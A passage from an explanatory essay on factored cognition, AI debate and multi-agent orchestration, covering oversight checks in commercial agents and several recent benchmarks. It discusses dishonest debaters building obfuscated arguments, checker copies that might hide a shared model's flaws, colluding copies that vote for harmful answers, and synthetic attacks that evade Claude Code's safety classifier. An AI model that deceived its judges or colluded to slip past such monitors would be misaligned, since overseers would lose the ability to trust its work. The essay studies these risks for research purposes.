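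However, the results depended heavily on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought had to decide whose opinion should count. The best settings for arguments with subclaims were the 1st percentile of the judgments and a threshold of 23%, which in effect let the most doubtful judge reject a step. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell below 60% and nine false claims passed.

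In eight of those nine cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. In one, the argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Both were reasonable, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated what was missing.

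Context caused a similar problem in an argument that a film was about high-school activists. It quoted the reviewer's references to "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the people in the film were older, but the evidence was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to about 200.

Small steps therefore didn't remove the hardest kind of check. A judge given a single step still had to check whether anything was missing, with less material than usual.

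The experiment has other limits. Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments knowing what the experiment was for. Some judges who saw subclaims also had more text to read than judges who saw only quotations. Even so, the results don't show whether adding subclaims helped. Factored cognition needs subclaims to help, because it relies on larger trees to handle harder questions.

### Arguments with no findable flaw

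Anyone who read the whole review could find the mistakes in those arguments. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse case, in which even the experts can't find the mistake. They were testing debate, a training method related to amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides who is right. In their tests, people played the debaters instead of AI systems, mostly on physics questions.

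Researchers studying debate found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, called an obfuscated argument, in which neither side could locate the error. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick some number X and make two claims:

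- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen range in two and repeat the tactic.

In this example, a judge might learn to distrust the style of argument. Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a similar difference in style in the physics debates, because honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. The steps a judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 900 to have a 90% chance.

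The same thing can happen in a tree of workers, even if nobody intends it, when the decomposition includes questions that the workers can't answer reliably. An orchestrator that divides a legal question into 200 points of detail may produce an argument that a lawyer knows is wrong but can't fault at any one point. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument can be trusted only if random checks would reveal a problem in it. Such an argument is either small enough to check most of it or robust enough to be right unless it contains many mistakes.

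### Making the estimator put a number on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The players have different jobs, and each round goes roughly like this:

1. The prover splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
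3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The players do the same with that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Let p be the estimator's probability for the chosen subclaim. Let z be 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if not, and let s be +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The prover's reward is proportional to

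s × (z − p).

In the last round, z comes from a person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it comes from the probabilities the estimator gives one level down, so the prover also earns rewards for exposing inconsistencies.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims for a false conclusion. Exactly one of them is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of

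0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator can still reject the conclusion because it judges that one of the ten claims must be false, even though it hasn't identified which one.

An estimator could unfairly use the same tactic against ten true subclaims. It would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points out on each subclaim. To protect honest provers, the rewards grow in each round, so that exposing a small error later can make up for a large loss earlier. This works only if the argument doesn't magnify small errors too much. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

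P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, exactly one step could be wrong every time, and the conclusion would then always fail. The earlier calculation gave a 37% chance of success because it assumed that errors were independent.

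The guarantee for honest provers needs several things to be true:

- The prover can correctly answer every question that might come up in its own argument.
- It can find at least one stable way to divide the argument.
- The person who judges the last step gets it right.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even without a stable argument, as long as the estimator can draw on the prover's abilities and use somewhat more computation. If a true conclusion has no stable argument, the debate rejects it along with the false ones, which makes the debate less useful but not less safe.

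The proof is still far from practical use. With five levels below the original question and ρ = 4, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, so training would have to detect a very small signal. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, or about a billion when q is ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with the wrong kind of probability.

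Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's view of the original problem much. She had always wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and this method rejects many of them. No one yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

An orchestrator should prefer answers that rest on several independent pieces of evidence. If a proxy statement, a company website and a recent announcement all name the same director, an error in one of them does little harm. Three websites that copied the same list, however, count as only one piece of evidence. When each worker builds on the previous worker's result, a single error can make the final answer wrong.

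### The checks that products use

Commercial agents have simpler checks. In Research, according to Anthropic, the citation agent gets the finished report and the documents behind it. It can't change the text, so it can leave an unsupported claim uncited but can't remove the claim. It also doesn't get documents that the workers never found, so if a worker missed one of Nvidia's directors, the user would get an incomplete list in which every name had a sound citation.

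In Anthropic's tests, a model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on criteria such as whether its claims match the sources and whether it covers everything the user asked about. Anthropic also tried separate judges for different criteria, but one judge with one prompt gave scores that were more consistent and closer to human judgments. It worked especially well when the test question had a known answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets. Without a known answer to compare against, a judge can check that a response covers every part of the request but can't detect that it overlooks an important study. Human testers still caught problems that the automated tests missed, including invented answers to unusual questions.

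Another kind of check verifies each finding separately. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine proposed changes to a program, each looking for different kinds of bug. A verification step then compares each suspected bug with how the code behaves. This removes false alarms, which would otherwise be a serious problem for a system that looks for rare errors. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

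The verifier examines only what the other agents suspected, so it can't catch a bug they all missed. A review that reports no issues is therefore much harder to trust than one that reports a bug. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's own code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This suggests that the service finds problems people had been letting through, but it doesn't measure how many remain. User ratings don't measure this either, because people can rate only the comments they receive.

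Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews workers' actions and reports, has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. According to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the reviewing model reads the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a developer's summary, adds that the model can block a dangerous task before the worker starts. When the worker finishes, the model reads its full history of actions and puts a warning at the top of the report if something looks wrong.

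*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to fool it, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it.

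Part of that improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Without that information, it sometimes couldn't distinguish a command that uploaded files for a routine backup from one that leaked them. The classifier is also designed to detect danger rather than mistakes, so it shouldn't block a worker that harmlessly reports the wrong directors.

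| Check | What it reads | What it can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation agent in Research | The finished report and the documents behind it | Whether the workers missed a document |
| Model judge in Anthropic's tests | The answer, against a list of criteria | Whether a relevant fact is missing, unless the test supplies it |
| Verifier in Code Review | Each suspected bug and the code's behaviour | Whether there are bugs that no agent suspected |
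| Auto mode's review of a worker | The task, the actions and the report | Whether a harmless report is true |

Anthropic's data also suggest that people's attention is better used on reviewing plans than on individual permission requests. Users reject only 3% of permission requests in Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, but people still seem to read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

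### Failures that start with the orchestrator

None of these checks would help much if the orchestrator had divided the task badly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, built four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, tested them on web research, programming and question answering, and sorted the failures by hand. On average, 67.7% of the failures came from errors in planning or assigning work, and 32.3% came from workers' errors, such as misusing a tool.

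The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79%, in a system that used news articles and a database of facts to answer questions. The orchestrator in that system often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers.

If a system like this fails on 30% of its tasks, workers' errors account for about 10 of those 30 percentage points. If a checker caught 90% of these errors, and each catch led to a correct result, the failure rate would fall only to about 21%.

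Blame is harder to divide than the percentages suggest. Sometimes the orchestrator noticed a worker's mistake, changed the plan to cope, and then lost track of the task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make the orchestrator look worse. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the proportions may differ for newer orchestrators.

Another experiment in the same paper used newer orchestrators with the same older workers. As an orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very good at checking its workers, scoring 97 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from their errors, but it still completed only 29% of the tasks.

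The plan is itself an answer to the question of how to divide the task. Confirming that it omits no important subtask is as hard as confirming that no relevant trial exists.

### When the checker shares the worker's model

The earlier arithmetic assumed that the checker was equally likely to catch every error. But a checker built on the worker's model will probably miss some errors for the same reason the worker made them. Checkers commonly share the worker's model. According to Anthropic, a user-defined worker in Claude Code runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it, unless someone chooses another. By default, then, a worker that reviews the conversation's code uses the same model that wrote it.

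Suppose 60% of a worker's errors are slips, such as copying a figure from the wrong row, and 40% come from something the model wrongly believes. A copy of the model catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the false beliefs. Overall it catches

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%,

which gives the chain of 100 steps about a 66% chance of being right. A second copy raises this to only about 72%, because most of the remaining errors are ones that every copy tends to miss. If the second checker's misses had nothing to do with the first's, the chance would be about 84%. Having several copies vote on each step runs into the same limit.

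Anthropic's study of dangerous commands shows that even a person and a model can miss the same things. The classifier let 116 commands through. If its misses had been unrelated to the testers', the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught six. Some of the commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. The misses of two copies of one model should overlap at least as much, though the study didn't test this.

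A fresh context helps only with mistakes that come from the programmer's conversation, such as a false assumption that the shop's charges are in pounds. It doesn't help with bad intentions. If a model would hide a flaw in its own work, a copy checking that work might agree to overlook the flaw.

Prover-estimator debate needs players with similar abilities, because a prover with much more knowledge than the estimator could build arguments the estimator couldn't assess. Unlike a copy that is only asked to look for mistakes, the estimator is rewarded in training whenever the prover loses, which gives it an incentive to use its knowledge against the prover. This incentive doesn't help when both players have learned the same falsehood. Training would correct that only if a debate happened to reach a point where the human judge knew better.

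## Systems that keep more of the properties, and what that costs

Copies of one model are wrong about the same facts, but they rarely make the same slip on the same step. MAKER, a system from November 2025, takes advantage of this by having its tiny workers vote on every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. MAKER is much closer to Ought's design than the commercial agents are.

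### One worker per move

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets 99.9% of its moves right would probably make a mistake within its first thousand moves.

Each MAKER worker makes a single move. Its context contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The worker replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next worker. The workers run on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

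The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again, which wastes little work because each reply covers only one move. In tests, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, because a confused worker tended to repeat itself. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted replies because they found that a worker that got the format wrong had often got the move wrong too.

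The remaining replies count as votes. Several workers answer the same question separately, and an answer wins when it leads every other answer by k votes. MAKER used k = 3, so the first three replies settle a move if they agree. If one vote is wrong, the right answer needs four votes.

To see how much this helps, assume that there are only two possible answers and that each vote is independently right with probability p. Whenever the right answer wins, it has exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. Therefore

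P(right answer wins) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 0.729 / 0.730, or about 99.86%. Voting reduces the error rate from one in 10 to one in 730 and takes fewer than four votes on average.

At that rate, a run of a million moves would still contain about 1,400 errors. But each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about nine times rarer, so a lead of eight would give a 98% chance of a run with no errors and would take about ten votes per move. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong only about once in a thousand moves, so a lead of three was enough.

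Voting is affordable only because the steps are small. A worker that gets each move right 90% of the time would get 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each worker 50 moves instead of one would make a reliable run more than 100 times as expensive.

The votes weren't perfectly independent, since the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. One move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspect replies removed some of these shared errors. If a model is usually wrong about a step, voting lowers accuracy further. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

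### Why the puzzle is an easy case

MAKER satisfies all six premises. Its workers are stateless, make one move each and affect one another only through recorded positions. The researchers supplied the strategy, and anyone can check a move against it. The messages are also very narrow. Twenty disks on three pegs have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible positions, and each worker also sees the previous move, so it can receive at most 21 billion different inputs. This is far closer to the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano guessed would probably be safe than to the 10³⁰ he thought probably unsafe.

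Meyerson and colleagues argue that such narrow workers would be easier to audit and confine, and less able to collude. This is plausible, but voting itself protects only against mistakes, because copies that shared a bad intention could all vote for the same harmful answer.

The puzzle has three features that most work lacks. Its strategy is known in advance, so no worker has to devise one. A worker can get everything it needs to know about earlier moves from the current position. Each step has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. In the transit comparison, by contrast, two honest workers might put maintenance costs at £212 million and £220 million, and the program would treat them as disagreeing.

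Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle partly because it separates carrying out a plan from thinking of one. In a preliminary experiment, workers proposed ways to split a problem and other workers voted on the proposals. The results were promising, but the problem was multiplying long numbers, which, like the puzzle, has a well-known method.

### A model that calls itself

Recursive language models let the model choose how to divide its input. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's context. At first, the main model sees little more than the input's length and opening words. It writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and call a model on each part. The environment keeps the results in other variables, and the main model sees only the beginning of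 anything its code prints.

These variables work much like Ought's pointers. In the search for board members, one variable could contain all the company filings. The main model could write a loop that sends each company's proxy statement to a separate worker with the question "Whom does this document list as directors?" Ought's tree needed 69 workspaces just to split the list of companies, and the loop would do this in a line or two. A reviewer could also read the loop once instead of seventy nearly identical messages.

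The method helps most when a question depends on nearly everything in the input. On OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 with one level of calls. The lists were about 32,000 tokens long and fit easily in GPT-5's context, so its low score by itself came from using a long context poorly.

With more levels, the workers can write code and make calls of their own. Three levels raised GPT-5's score on that test to 76. But on a related test, a second level lowered the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues blamed the drop on the model's frequent coding errors, which spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls and much higher token use.

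People's advice on how to divide a task can help considerably. On a set of hard reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone, 51% as a recursive model and 66% when the researchers added hints about decomposition. On the mathematics problems, its score fell from 26% to 6% when it divided the work its own way, and rose to 32% with the hints.

With one level of calls, the workers are stateless and isolated and have no tools. They aren't fully bounded, because the main model can send them long passages and make any number of calls. Without hints, nobody endorses the decomposition either.

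### An orchestrator that can only delegate or finish

Most orchestrators can also search, edit files or run commands themselves. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed that ability in *AORCHESTRA*. Their orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. To delegate, it must specify the worker's instruction, context, tools and model. The worker sees only that instruction and context, and returns a summary, any files it produced and any errors.

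Ought's workers were similarly restricted and could only reply, take notes or ask questions. The restriction makes the record more useful because the orchestrator can't quietly do part of the job itself. To get anything done in the outside world, it has to put it in an instruction to a worker.

The workers are much less restricted. Each can take up to 50 steps and, on programming tasks, use the command line. Successive workers also change the same project, so earlier ones can influence later ones through its files.

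With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80% of GAIA, the test of tasks that need tools, compared with 49% for a simple single agent on the same model. It cost $0.79 per task, about 11 times as much as the single agent.

Ruan and colleagues also tested how much context a worker should get. On 50 GAIA tasks, the system scored 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant context, 86% when workers received only an instruction, and 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole context. Selected context led by just five or six tasks, so the results are only suggestive, but they are no evidence that workers need to see everything.

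### Ordinary settings that help

Users of commercial agents can restore some properties without building a new system. In Claude Code, a worker that only has tools for reading and searching files can't leave anything behind for other workers. If all the workers running together are read-only, and the orchestrator doesn't edit files in the meantime, they can't affect one another through files. The built-in Explore worker comes close to this, since Anthropic denies it the tools for writing and editing, and the orchestrator can use it only once. But users have to choose the tools carefully. One of Anthropic's example code reviewers also has the command line, which it could use to change files.

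A fixed workflow restores endorsement because a person decides in advance which workers to create, what each will do and how to combine their answers. In the board member example, a script could fetch each company's latest proxy statement, ask one worker to list the directors and ask another to check the list against the document. People could examine this procedure once and use it every quarter. It would fail on a company that had just split from its parent and hadn't yet published a proxy statement, unless somebody had planned for that.

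Claude Code can write such a script itself. The script is readable, but a person would still have to review it before the workers start, because a model chose the decomposition.

| System | Premises it largely meets | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAKER | All six | Works only where the strategy and the steps are known |
| Recursive model, one level | Stateless, isolated, readable | Long inputs, unlimited calls, no endorsement |
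| AOrchestra | Stateless per task, readable | Large tasks, shared files, no endorsement |
| One-shot, read-only workers | Stateless per task, isolated while nobody edits | Large tasks, no endorsement |
| Fixed workflow | Readable, endorsed | The rest depends on the workers |

None of these systems guarantees checkable answers on open-ended tasks, because that depends mostly on the question.

### Why products move the other way

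Companies want more agents because they can perform better. In Anthropic's internal tests, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic also found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the extra performance took nearly four times the tokens of a single agent.

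Those tokens may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on a problem.

Anthropic's reasons for wanting workers to coordinate also concern performance. One slow search can delay a whole group of workers. If workers ran on their own schedules, they could start new workers as soon as those would be useful. Anthropic expected these gains to justify the added complexity as tasks grew longer, but warned that errors could spread between workers and that their information would be harder to keep consistent.

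More communication has a direct cost too. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens left for each agent's reasoning when K agents exchange messages over T rounds:

(B − total overhead) / (K × T)

B is the total budget, and the overhead consists of instructions, role descriptions and repeated messages. Suppose B is 100,000 tokens and each agent has an overhead of 4,000. A single agent has 96,000 tokens for reasoning. Five agents that each report once have 16,000 each, and five agents that talk for three rounds each have about 5,300 per round. By this measure, Ought's rule against conversation between workers leaves each worker more tokens per round.

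### Cognition's case for sharing everything

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, objected to isolated workers because they make incompatible choices. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, June 2025) gives the example of a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker builds the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario. The second makes a bird that doesn't match the scenery and doesn't move as it should.

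Yan argued that giving both workers the original request wouldn't be enough, because the orchestrator's context usually contains other relevant details from the conversation and its tools. He recommended sharing each agent's full history. Even then, two workers running at the same time can't access each other's latest decisions, and might draw the bird and the background in different styles. He therefore defaulted to a single agent that does everything in order, with earlier work summarized if its context fills up.

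This conflicts with factored cognition. If every action depends on decisions made throughout the project, a worker that sees only its own question will often get something wrong. Ought's parent worker could specify the art style in both questions, but only if it realised the style mattered.

Ten months later, Cognition had found some multi-agent designs that worked. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) recommended that several agents contribute ideas while only one makes changes. Cognition's review agent found an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submitted, and about 58% of them were severe. To Yan's surprise, the review worked best when the reviewer shared no context with Devin. The reviewer then had less text to distract it and could question instructions that Devin had accepted.

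Yan still kept shared context for some jobs. When one model asks a stronger one for advice, Cognition gives the adviser a copy of the whole conversation. He also still thought that groups of agents writing in parallel rarely worked well. His revision suggests that an agent making changes needs shared context because each change has to fit earlier decisions, but that a reviewer looking for mistakes can benefit from not knowing those decisions.

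### What recent measurements show

Some of the reported advantage of multi-agent systems disappears when single agents can use as many reasoning tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared the two with equal token budgets and found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts. A worker's report can't contain more information about the answer than the documents it came from, so an agent that makes perfect use of those documents should do at least as well as an orchestrator that reads only the reports.

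Real agents don't use long contexts perfectly, as GPT-5's score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs shows. Tran and Kiela's argument implies that teams become competitive exactly when a single agent uses its context imperfectly. *SwarmBench* also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, working as a single agent, improved on most of the four types of task when its budget was raised to match a swarm's.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tests pairs of models on tasks that each model could solve alone, so any shortfall comes from working together. The size of the shortfall varied with the task and the pairing.

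Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of commercial programming agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* compares Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without workers. The gains from using workers were modest, while token use rose by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31 and average running times increased for all three products.

On 100 small bug fixes, Codex solved 71 tasks either way, while Claude Code fell from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code from 77 to 59. Workers did better on LoopsBench, which had the longest tasks. Claude Code went from solving two of its 28 tasks to solving six, Codex solved one more, and Kimi Code solved the same number.

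In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing genetic data. It gave 22 commands to 20 workers and waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when time ran out, so Kimi Code never combined or tested the work. Five other workers had already saved usable files. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Li and colleagues also classified 804 coordination failures by hand, and 33% were problems with shared files and merging. Only 3.5% were incomplete instructions or missing agreements between workers, which Yan worried about. Missing context may be harder to spot in a transcript than an overwritten file, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the result suggests that these products would gain more from better isolation than from sharing more context.

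Shared context can also hurt the orchestrator's performance. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which a simple status check copied a worker's entire transcript into the main conversation, adding tens of thousands of tokens that then stayed in the orchestrator's context. This was a single incident, but it illustrates why an orchestrator may work better when it receives only answers.

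Small workers can also save money. *Delegent* (2026) passed parts of the work to a cheaper model and cut costs to between 38% and 57% of those of a leading model working alone, without losing performance. However, short programming tasks took about twice as long.

### When safety and performance conflict

The clearest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched computing budgets. In one structure, workers communicated only with an orchestrator. In another, they could also message one another. This table shows how each compared with a single agent:

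| Task | Orchestrator only | Orchestrator and messages between workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +73.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −39.1% |

On financial analysis, the more isolated structure did better, with just over half the coordination overhead. Isolation did no harm there because the work divided naturally into separate questions. In Minecraft, a game in which players build objects from materials, messages helped somewhat, but a single agent did far better than either team. To make a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and did the crafting. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different workers, although only the crafting needed a worker.

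Isolating the workers worked less well for web browsing. A team of equals that discussed its findings did 9.2% better than a single agent, while an orchestrator whose workers couldn't talk to each other did only 0.2% better. A clue that one agent finds may change what another should search for.

Whether the safety properties hold depends more on how much a worker needs to know about earlier work than on whether the task is parallel or sequential. MAKER keeps them in the Towers of Hanoi, where every move depends on the one before, but a position in the puzzle fits on one line. The history of a software project includes hundreds of small decisions, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

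The properties also differ in their drawbacks. Fresh contexts and isolation often improve performance, as with Cognition's reviewer and the financial analysis. Endorsing the decomposition mainly takes people's time. Tight bounds have the greatest drawbacks, because an open-ended task has to be split into pieces much smaller than the ones current models can handle, and each split can lose information.

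The hardest case is a long project in which one worker discovers something that should change another's work. Yan considers this an open problem. In the online shop, the worker that converts charges to pence could prevent the mistake immediately by messaging the worker adding the delivery fee. Under Ought's rules, the first worker would include the warning in its answer, and the orchestrator would ask a new worker to add the fee in pence. That records the first worker's influence, but the shop pays for the delivery work twice.
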